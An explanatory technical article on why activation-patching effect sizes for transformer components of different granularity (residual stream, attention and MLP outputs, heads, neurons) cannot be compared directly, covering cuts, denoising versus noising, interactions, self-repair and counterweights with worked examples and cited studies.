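# Why comparing patching effect sizes across components of different granularity can mislead

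## What does activation patching measure, and which parts of a model can be patched?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect a given output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values (the activations) from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks to explain what they compute. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though some use one of these names only for a particular variant.

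Researchers usually use activation patching for localization, which means finding where in a model a behaviour comes from. They patch components of very different sizes, from the complete internal state at one depth of the network down to a single neuron. They often report the results as fractions, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the behaviour is fully restored. The meaning of such a fraction depends on the model's architecture and the details of the experiment.

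### The model as a running sum

Most language models are decoder transformers, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each token position starts with an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its place in the text, and this vector goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons.

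Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any given position, the stream after layer *l* is

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_{l,h} + \text{mlp}_l$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

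GPT-2 small, a much-studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, each head works in 64 dimensions, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Unrolling the equation above gives the final state at a position as a sum of 157 vectors (leaving aside some constant terms): one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. These vectors are not independent, because every head and MLP takes its input from a stream that earlier ones have already changed.

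### Three runs on one pair of prompts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one of two names comes up twice. One of their prompts reads: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Exchanging the second "John" for "Mary" produces a corrupted prompt, identical except for one word, whose right continuation is "John". A patching experiment on this pair takes three runs:

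1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher substitutes the stored clean activation. Everything later in the model then recomputes from there.

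Most researchers score the output with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. The corrupted prompt is a sentence of the same type with the names' roles exchanged, so its logit difference, still calculated as "Mary" minus "John", should average near −3.56.

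Recovery places the patched run on the line between these two values:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalize the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch restores the clean logit difference. Scores can fall outside this range because some heads push against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda treat the size of the effect as an indication of how important the activation is. The method is now used well beyond GPT-2, and *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies it head by head to models that take images as well as text.

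Logits are preferable to probabilities because the residual stream is a sum. A component that adds a vector to the stream also adds a certain amount to the logit difference, apart from the final rescaling. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

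The same recovery score can result from different effects. If a patch moves the logit difference from −3.56 to 0, the recovery is 0.5 whether the patch supplied half of the evidence for "Mary" or only destroyed the model's preference for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

Recovery also depends on the choice of prompts, because a patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, as in the example above, and patched every head in turn, only one of the three had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

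### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, which puts clean values into a corrupted run, is called denoising. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, so recovery starts at 1 and a successful patch lowers it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour while the rest of the input stays corrupted, whereas noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it while the rest stays clean.

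Denoising and noising results can disagree whenever a later component needs two inputs together, or can work with either of two. If denoising one head gives a recovery of 0.4 and noising another causes a drop of 0.4, the two results therefore measure different things, even though the heads are the same size and the numbers match.

### The units, from coarse to fine

Activation patching can replace almost any intermediate value in a transformer. The table lists the common choices for GPT-2 small on the 14-token Mary-and-John prompt, with counts calculated from the dimensions given earlier.

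| Unit | Numbers replaced | Units of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Residual state before a layer, all positions | 10,752 | 12 |
| Residual state before a layer, one position | 768 | 168 |
| Attention output or MLP output, one position | 768 | 168 of each |
| Head, one position | 64 | 2,016 |
| MLP neuron, one position | 1 | 516,096 |
| Learned direction, one position | 1 (the coordinate along it) | no fixed number |
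| Connection between two heads | the sender's output, as input to one receiver only | 9,504 pairs of heads |

A learned direction is a weighted combination of many activations that may correspond to a recognizable concept. The weights are not part of the original model, so researchers have to find them by training an additional model, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active directions). To patch a connection, researchers change a component's output only where one particular later component takes it as input, which is called path patching.

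Many of these units contain others. The residual state at one position is a slice of the state at all positions. An attention output is the sum of 12 head outputs, and an MLP output is the sum of the contributions of its 3,072 neurons. The residual state just before the tenth layer is the sum of the embedding, 108 head outputs and 9 MLP outputs at that position, so patching it replaces all of them at once, including any information that earlier layers brought in from other positions. Counting the replaced values does not show this, because a residual state and a single MLP output each have 768.

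### Total effect and direct effect

An ordinary patching experiment measures a total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the patch. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the effect of intervening on a component and letting the changes spread freely through the rest of the network. The direct effect counts only the change that travels straight from the component to the output. The terminology varies. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, reserves "total effect" for the result of changing the input and calls the result of intervening on a component its indirect effect.

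The two quantities can differ greatly, as they do in the GPT-2 circuit. Four heads in the middle of the model, which Wang and colleagues named S-Inhibition heads, steer the attention of the name movers away from the repeated name. They are not among the few late heads with a strong direct effect on the logits. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these four heads with activations from sentences where the two names had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name's logit now exceeded the right name's by almost as much as it had trailed before. Nearly all of that change reached the output through other heads.

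The total effect of patching a component depends on both the component and how the rest of the model reacts to the patch. McGrath and colleagues measured total and direct effects for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger, even though damage to a component might be expected to also harm whatever depends on it. Later layers changed their outputs in ways that partly cancelled the intervention.

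### Starting coarse, and the scale that results

The usual advice is to begin with large units. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally using path patching to test which of them interact. One reason is compute. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* (2023) that every patch requires its own forward pass, which is practical for whole residual states but soon becomes impractical for neurons. By the counts in the table, a sweep over residual states at single positions takes 168 runs for one pair of prompts, while the same sweep over neurons takes more than half a million.

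In their survey, Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that layers and their attention or MLP parts have "little explanatory power", because a layer encodes many features at once and plays many causal roles. These components serve better as starting points for finer work. A model has few full layers, though, so even slow methods can test all of them, which may be enough for someone who only wants a rough location.

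A researcher who follows this advice ends up with recovery values for units of several sizes, which are natural to compare. The widely used interpretability library TransformerLens makes this convenient, since one function in its `transformer_lens.patching` module patches residual states, attention outputs and MLP outputs in turn and returns all three sets of results in a single array. Textbook accounts also encourage a uniform reading. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a score near 1.0 indicates that the patched component is a sufficient causal mediator, whatever the component is.

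Comparisons between components of different sizes also appear outside patching. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of models that predict the rank of elliptic curves, reports that one MLP layer contributes 7.5 times as much to the output as individual attention heads do. Both quantities are direct contributions to the final logits, so they are the same kind of measurement, but the comparison is still between a whole MLP layer and one head out of several.

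Suppose that a sweep over GPT-2 small gave a recovery of 0.9 for a residual state late in the model, 0.3 for an MLP output and 0.2 for a head (the figures are invented). All three share a formula, a pair of prompts and a range, and each measures what happens to the output if someone replaces that unit and leaves the rest of the model to react. They are comparable in that sense, but they don't show that the residual state does three times as much processing as the MLP. The residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues stress, does no processing of its own. It holds the sum of what the heads and MLPs have written, and the 0.9 measures the effect of replacing that sum.

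## What does a patch of the whole residual stream carry?

Unrolled as far as layer *L*, the running sum at position *t* is

$$x_{L,t} = e_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \text{head}_{l,h,t} + \text{mlp}_{l,t}\Big)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding. A patch replaces every term at once, and its effect on the output depends on how many positions the researcher patches and how late in the model. In some cases the architecture alone determines the result, and the experiment can only confirm it.

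### All positions at once

Everything a decoder transformer does after layer *L* is a function of the states it has at that point, one for each of the *T* positions. Call this function $f_L$. If a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites all *T* states with their clean values, the later layers receive exactly the inputs they had in the clean run, and they compute the same output:

$$LD_{\text{patched}} = f_L(x^{\text{clean}}_{L,1}, \dots, x^{\text{clean}}_{L,T}) = LD_{\text{clean}}$$

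Recovery is therefore 1 for any layer and any pair of prompts with different outputs. The *T* states form a cut, a set of activations that every path from input to output must pass through. Replacing a whole cut gives the same output as running the model on the other prompt. In GPT-2 small, patching all positions gives a recovery of 1 even before the first layer, when the model has only looked up the embeddings.

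The argument assumes that no connection bypasses the patched states and that the code replaces the complete sum. The second assumption can fail without an error message. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes this problem for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Each Mamba block returns its own output and the accumulated stream as two separate tensors, and the stream after that block is their sum. The accumulated tensor alone lacks that block's output, and it differs from the true state by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the model and by over 90 per cent at either end.

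Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran the all-positions experiment on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. On a task where the answer is $a \cdot b + c$, they replaced the full residual stream after each of the 18 layers and recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction at every layer. This result is, as they write, "consistent with a highly distributed representation", but it is equally consistent with a single head performing the whole computation. A network with random weights would show the same recovery, provided its outputs on the two inputs differed.

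Patching single heads in the same study gave much smaller numbers. The best head recovered 13.2 per cent, and the largest effects of the other two heads were negative, at −25.5 and −18.5 per cent. These figures come from a different task, the square of the sum of 50 inputs, so they are not directly comparable with the 100 per cent. Even on the same task, the comparison would be weak evidence of how widely computation is spread across the model, because patching the whole residual stream was bound to give 100 per cent.

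The effects of smaller patches on the multiplication task did vary with depth. Gupta and colleagues replaced the attention output for one group of features at a time. Patching the group containing the corrupted input *b* recovered over 100 per cent in layers 0 to 4. Patching the group containing the label, where the model forms its prediction, recovered almost nothing in the early layers but about 100 per cent at layer 17. This pattern helps locate the relevant signal at each depth.

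### One position at a time

Most residual sweeps patch a single position. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) restrict their main residual patches to the last token before the model's choice, explaining that patching all positions is uninformative. When only one position is patched, the others stay corrupted and later heads still read from them. The patch supplies the information that had reached that position by layer *L* in the clean run, and its recovery depends on whether this outweighs the corrupted information that arrives afterwards.

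The architecture still determines both ends of such a sweep. The Mary-and-John prompts, for example, differ in one word. Before the first layer, the state at the last position is the same in both runs, so patching it gives a recovery of 0. After the last layer, the model calculates its prediction from the last position alone, so patching the state there gives a recovery of 1. The recovery must therefore get from 0 to 1 somewhere in between. At the position of the changed word, the recovery starts at 1, because the embedding there contains the entire difference between the prompts, and ends at 0.

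A recovery close to 1 at the last position of the last layer is therefore no evidence that the last layer matters, though researchers sometimes use it to check their code. Jiang patched the position where the model gives its answer in a 24-layer Mamba, fine-tuned to track whether a string has an odd number of ones and to count how deeply brackets are nested. Recovery at the final layer was 1.000 on both tasks, which Jiang calls trivial. One layer earlier, it was 0.975 and 0.984. Those values could have been lower, since the last block could still read corrupted states, so they show that this block brought in little that changed the answer.

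In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of its conversation partner. Their patch added the difference between two conversations to the residual stream, and they measured the effect at the last layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. In a control they called "trivial recovery", they patched at that same layer, and the effect averaged 1.01. It should be about 1 there whatever the patched vector contains.

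In Okamoto and Sarti's sweep over 48 pairs of conversations, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 of 80. The effect was bound to rise, so the finding is where it rose. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best at layer 8, and Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise well before it uses it. Another, less interesting explanation is that a patch just before the model's next turn leaves the partner's messages unchanged, so heads after layer 8 can read the expertise from them again.

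### Why a residual sweep misses the work of MLPs

In most transformers, each layer applies attention first and the MLP second:

$$x'_{l,t} = x_{l-1,t} + \text{attn}_{l,t} \qquad\qquad x_{l,t} = x'_{l,t} + \text{MLP}_l(x'_{l,t})$$

Consider two patches at position *t*, one just before the MLP and one just after it.

1. The patch before the MLP sets $x'_{l,t}$ to its clean value. The MLP then receives a clean input and computes its clean output, so the state after the layer is the clean $x_{l,t}$.
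2. The patch after the MLP sets $x_{l,t}$ to its clean value directly.

Neither patch changes the state at any other position after layer *l*, because the MLP moves no information between positions. The two runs are therefore identical from there on, and their recoveries are exactly equal. This holds for both denoising and noising, at any position, with any metric, and however much the MLP contributes. The rescaling (normalization) before each part doesn't change this, because it also acts on each position separately.

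Only attention can therefore change the recovery from one layer to the next. At the last position, a rise means the heads in that layer brought in useful information from other positions. At earlier positions, recovery can also fall, because heads have already copied corrupted information from there to later positions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results include an incidental check. For each site in Qwen3-4B, they subtracted the recovery under denoising from the damage under noising. In the residual stream, this difference peaked near 0.39 in the middle of layer 22 and at the start of layer 23. These are the states immediately before and after layer 22's MLP, so their values had to be equal.

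Some models, such as GPT-J, instead run attention and the MLP in parallel, as Zhang and Nanda mention. Both take the same input, and the model adds both results to the stream, so there is no state between them. Patches before and after such a block generally give different recoveries, but the difference still comes from attention alone. A patch before the block already gives the MLP its clean input at that position, so the MLP's output there is clean in both cases.

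This makes a plateau in a residual sweep easy to misread. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one whose internals have been deliberately scrambled. It infers from a residual sweep that most of the relevant computation in the ordinary model "concludes by layer 8", after which the model only preserves the information. The plateau does suggest that later heads bring in little of importance, but the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 could transform the state completely without moving the curve. The paper also patches attention and MLP outputs separately, which can detect that kind of change.

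### A worked example

A small linear model shows how these facts affect a ranking. Consider only the final position, and suppose that the logit difference there is 0 in the corrupted run and 8 in the clean run. Four components account for the gap:

- In layer 1, head A has a direct effect of 2 on the logit difference, and head C has a direct effect of 1.
- In layer 2, head B reads from other positions and has a direct effect of 1. The MLP has a direct effect of 4, and it computes this entirely from what A wrote.

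The table gives the total effect of denoising each site.

| Site patched at the final position | What the patch restores | Total effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 directly, 4 through the MLP | 6 | 0.75 |
| Head C | 1 directly | 1 | 0.125 |
| Head B | 1 directly | 1 | 0.125 |
| MLP of layer 2 | 4 directly | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stream after layer 1 | A, C and the MLP's response to A | 7 | 0.875 |
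| Stream between head B and the MLP | everything | 8 | 1 |
| Stream after layer 2 | everything | 8 | 1 |

The effects of the four components sum to 12, but the gap is only 8, which is also the sum of their direct effects. The extra 4 is the MLP's contribution, which is counted twice, once as the MLP's own effect and once as part of A's. The individual measurements are still correct, since patching A raises the logit difference by 6 and patching the MLP raises it by 4.

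The two late stream states rank first, with a recovery of 1, although neither computes anything. They score highest because, at those points, the final position already holds what each of the four components has contributed or the information from which it will compute its contribution.

Subtracting the scores of neighbouring stream patches can assign one layer's contribution to another. Patching the stream after layer 2 scores 8 and patching it after layer 1 scores 7, which leaves 1 for layer 2. That 1 is B's contribution and omits the MLP's 4, which is half of the final logit difference. The patch after layer 1 already restores A's output, and the MLP then computes its normal output from it, so the subtraction counts the MLP's 4 towards layer 1.

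A stronger MLP makes the error worse. If the MLP turned A's output into 40 instead of 4, the gap would be 44, and patching the stream after layer 1 would recover 43 units, or 0.98 of the gap. Layer 2 would write 41 of the 44 units, but its apparent share would shrink from one eighth to one forty-fourth.

### Stream patches beside component patches

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why language models often use a word that the prompt tells them to avoid. Rana ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), on 250 prompts with and without the prohibition. Half of the prompts led to the forbidden word. Rana then copied activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, at the position where the model begins its answer, and measured the change in the probability of the forbidden word. One set of patches replaced the residual stream after a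 layer, and another replaced only that layer's attention output.

Stream patches in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. When the model had obeyed, patches in later layers undid the suppression, raising the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. When it had disobeyed, they lowered the probability by up to 0.15, because the prohibition had often made the word more likely. No attention-output patch changed the probability by more than 0.10. Rana concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and disobeying, and that no single layer's attention output at this position does.

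Layer 27 is the last layer, and the model predicts from the patched position, so the patch there reproduces the output of the run without the prohibition. The 0.38 is therefore the average gap between two unpatched runs. It measures the entire effect of the prohibition, whereas the 0.10 measures the effect of one layer's attention. The stream patch at layer 26 is more informative because it restored roughly 63 per cent of that gap while the heads of layer 27 could still attend to the prohibition.

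The MLPs probably matter a lot here, but neither set of patches measured them. Rana also calculated how much each part of layer 27 adds directly to the logit of the forbidden word, for prompts where that word was the most natural answer. The MLP added 9.7 when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed, a difference of 2.7. Attention subtracted 1.2 when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it disobeyed, a difference of 0.4. A stream sweep cannot reveal this contrast because it gives the same values before and after each MLP.

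Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched all three types of site. They used 160 pairs of prompts asking Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, whether a goal was short-term or long-term. With "short" as the clean answer, patching the stream at the final token gave a recovery of 0.84 at the input to layer 27. The highest recovery from patching an attention output was 0.308, at layer 24, and the highest from an MLP output was 0.131, at layer 27. In a related experiment with gradient-based estimates, scores for the residual stream were ten times larger than those for attention or MLPs. They correctly attribute this difference to the cumulative nature of the stream.

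They also subtract neighbouring values of the residual curve and call layer 22 the largest single contributor, with a step of 0.221. Like the same subtraction in the worked example, this leaves out the MLPs. It can also shift the credit by one layer. The curve gives recoveries at the inputs to layers, so a rise that ends at the input to layer 22 must come from attention in layer 21. The separate attention patches fit this reading well. They are strongest at layers 21, 24, 26 and 30, and three of the five largest steps in the residual curve, at 22, 25 and 27, come one layer after one of these.

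### The carrier of a signal and its source

*Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, a tutorial that patches every layer and token of Llama-3.3-70B, warns that a residual patch does not identify which part of the model created the information it carries. Patching heads and MLPs can leave the same ambiguity, since a head may score highly only because it collects signals that earlier components produced.

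*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for the source in the model's parameters. The method gives the same input to two models with the same architecture, such as a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. The researcher copies the weights of one head or neuron from the instruction-trained model into the base model and measures how far this restores an internal state associated with following the instruction. The score is a fraction of the gap between the two models, much like recovery.

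In the worked example, suppose that training changed only head A, and that the MLP could already process A's output. Copying A's weights into the base model then restores A's contribution of 2 and the MLP's contribution of 4. Copying the MLP's weights restores nothing, because they are the same in both models, but activation patching would still give the MLP an effect of 4. The residual stream has no weights to copy, so it can't be included in this comparison.

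Sun and colleagues found a similar split in Llama-3.2-3B, on a task that requires answers in all capital letters. They patched weights from the trained model into the base model and, for comparison, did the same with activations. Activation patching picked out mostly heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out mostly neurons in the early layers, and the two sets overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model helped only slightly. Restoring the early neurons helped much more.

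They then traced which neurons supply each of the top 20 heads. On average, weight patching had already found about half of these neurons, although across six tasks the average was closer to a third. This supports the idea that early neurons produce the signal and the heads gather it.

Weight patching only locates where training changed the model, so it can miss a component that is essential but relies on weights the base model already had. In the example, the MLP supplies 4 of the 8 units but would score zero. A weight patch also measures a total effect, because everything downstream responds to it, so the scores of different components can overlap just as they do in activation patching.

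### When information arrives at a position

Residual sweeps work well for finding when information reaches a position. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used them on Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model calculates the option's score from a marker token placed before them. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. They then copied states from the original input into the altered one, a few kinds of token at a time. The table shows the share of the original result that each patch restored, on two of their four sets of options.

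| States patched | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows show that the names matter most up to layer 15 and the markers matter most from layer 16. A different experiment supports this. When Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from attending to their own names in layers 14 to 17, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent. The bottom row shows that a larger patch doesn't reveal this change, because all the option tokens together are close to a cut. Across the whole experiment, patching them restored at least 0.86 at every layer.

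Information can arrive at a position before patching that position restores the answer. A probe could decode the name from the marker states as early as layer 0, yet patching the markers at layer 12 restored almost nothing. This is because the markers read from the name positions again between layers 13 and 16, and in the patched run those names were still wrong. The information may therefore be present at an early layer even when recovery is low, because the patched state is not enough to determine the answer while the model can still read the original source.

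A whole-stream patch also carries everything else at its position. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a complete residual state may transfer its meaning, how far the computation has progressed and other contextual information all at once. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives an example of how the contents change with depth. It tested Llama on weekday questions, replacing the layer 15 state at the last position of "five days after Thursday" with the one from "two days after Monday". In 81 per cent of cases the model answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday, so the patch had carried the number but not the day.

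Patching the day token stopped having an effect after about layer 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. The number is already there by then, so patching the whole state at that position would not transfer the day alone at any layer.

The layer where recovery rises can help a researcher choose which heads to examine next. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) patched the stream at the last token and found the largest rise in recovery at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. It then patched that layer's heads one at a time, with the layer's entire attention output as a reference. This order makes sense because only attention could have caused the rise. At an earlier site, in layer 14, patching a single clean head into an otherwise corrupted stream had almost no effect, so the experiment also restored the stream from layer 13 at the same position.

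## Why do the effects of the parts not add up to the effect of the whole?

Suppose a researcher patches two components separately and then patches them together. The joint effect usually differs from the sum of the separate effects, and the difference is their interaction:

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Here $E$ is the total effect of a patch on the output. The interaction is positive when two components have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their separate effects overlap. In the linear example above, head A and the MLP have an interaction of −4 because both of their separate effects include the MLP's contribution.

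Larger groups have interactions of higher order. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write the effect of removing a set of components as a sum with one term for every non-empty subset. Each term is the part of that subset's joint effect that its smaller subsets leave unexplained. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and therefore 4,095 such terms. Patching the heads one at a time measures 12 of them, while patching the layer's attention output measures the sum of all 4,095. The two results agree only if the other 4,083 terms sum to zero. (Shapley values are one way of sharing those terms out among the heads.)

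Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs, so the overlap in the linear example cannot arise between them. Their interactions come from nonlinear steps later in the model.

### AND and OR gates

The simplest nonlinear step is a later component that combines two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two extreme versions. An AND gate is active only if both inputs, A and B, are active, while an OR gate needs only one. The table gives numbers for both gates, assuming A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising effects are gains in the output, and noising effects are losses.

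| Gate and direction of patching | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND, noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR, denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR, noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

For each gate, the sign of the interaction flips with the direction of patching. This is true of any two parallel components that carry the whole difference between the runs. Noising A leaves A corrupted and B clean, which is exactly the state that denoising B produces. So the loss from noising A is the full gap minus the gain from denoising B:

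$$E_{\text{noise}}(A) = E(A,B) - E_{\text{denoise}}(B)$$

Adding the matching equation for B shows that the noising interaction is the negative of the denoising interaction. With more components, noising one is equivalent to denoising all the others.

The direction of patching can determine whether small units look unimportant. Suppose the 12 heads of one layer carry the whole difference between two prompts, and a later component needs all 12. Denoising any single head has an effect of 0 and noising any single head has an effect of 1, so the 12 scores sum to 0 for denoising and 12 for noising. If the later component needs any one head, these sums are reversed. If it needs at least six, every head scores 0 in both directions, because one clean head is too few and 11 are enough. Patching the whole layer has an effect of 1 in all three cases.

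A small component can get a higher patching score than a larger one it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore gives full recovery for a single number and none for a whole head, while noising shows an effect for both.

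The result also depends on how much the two prompts differ. If the corrupted prompt changed only "Nobel", the neuron would already receive "Peace", and denoising the head would restore the answer. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in few respects, because this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

### Self-repair

OR gates appear in trained models as self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has removed. Self-repair partly explains why McGrath and colleagues found that later layers cancelled some of their interventions. In one of their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. In the middle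 layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because their model was trained without it.

The 70 per cent figure refers to whole attention layers, but Heimersheim and Nanda use it as a rough guide for heads as well. Suppose a head contributes 10 to the logit difference and has a backup that is inactive in the clean run. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 10, but the backup restores 7, so the measured effect is 3. Removing the backup alone has no effect. Removing both lowers the logit difference by the full 10, so their interaction is 7. A head that contributes only 4 but has no backup would have a measured effect of 4 and rank above the head that contributes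 10.

Patching a layer's whole attention output does not solve this problem. Heads in the same layer read the same input and cannot react to changes in each other, so a backup that reacts must be in a later layer. Patching the first head's entire layer still triggers the backup, and the effect is still 3. Patching the residual stream after the backup's layer replaces the contributions of both heads, and the effect is 10. Patching the stream instead of a head can therefore more than triple the measured effect, even if no third component is involved.

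### Backups and counterweights

A different mechanism can produce the same net loss of 3. Suppose the later component always cancels 70 per cent of what the head writes, even without an intervention. In the clean run, the head contributes 10 and the later component contributes −7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the output falls by 3. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, and include it alongside true self-repair in a toy model of how a component's total effect can vanish.

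| Component removed | Later component is a dormant backup | Later component is a constant counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 3 | 3 |
| Later component alone | 0 | −7 |
| Both | 10 | 3 |
| Interaction | 7 | 7 |

The head's score and the interaction are the same in both columns, so the two mechanisms differ only in the effect of the later component alone and in the joint effect. For a counterweight, patching both components together also gives 3, so patching the larger unit does not reveal a hidden effect of 10.

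Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is of this second kind. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set them to a series of values. They then measured how much other, later neurons and directions contributed:

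$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the main neurons have their clean values, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have the values from the opposite version of the statement. The measurements lay close to straight lines, and lines fitted to three of the values predicted the others well. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would instead show a flat stretch and then a rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights. One neuron's contribution in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the main signal weakened and then reversed.

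The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. They also measured an interaction between single neurons in the models with two main neurons. Slightly weakening both neurons changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone.

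In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found constant opposition on a larger scale. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the one from the layer before. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, where 0 would mean the vectors are unrelated. The opposition was present in ordinary runs, and its strength changed when they altered the preceding layer's output. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. This makes counterweights more plausible as a general explanation, though they measured the vectors' directions, not their effect on an answer. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on self-repair, was one of the two families without the pattern.

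Gong and colleagues present evidence for dormant backups in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. As the table above shows, either mechanism can produce a positive interaction, so this ratio does not distinguish between them.

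Gong and colleagues also scored every other head by how much its effect grew after they removed the name movers. This score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model. The ranking depended on removing the right heads, since the figure fell to about 40 per cent when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. They also prove that the usual measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activation and gradient and an effect of 0.

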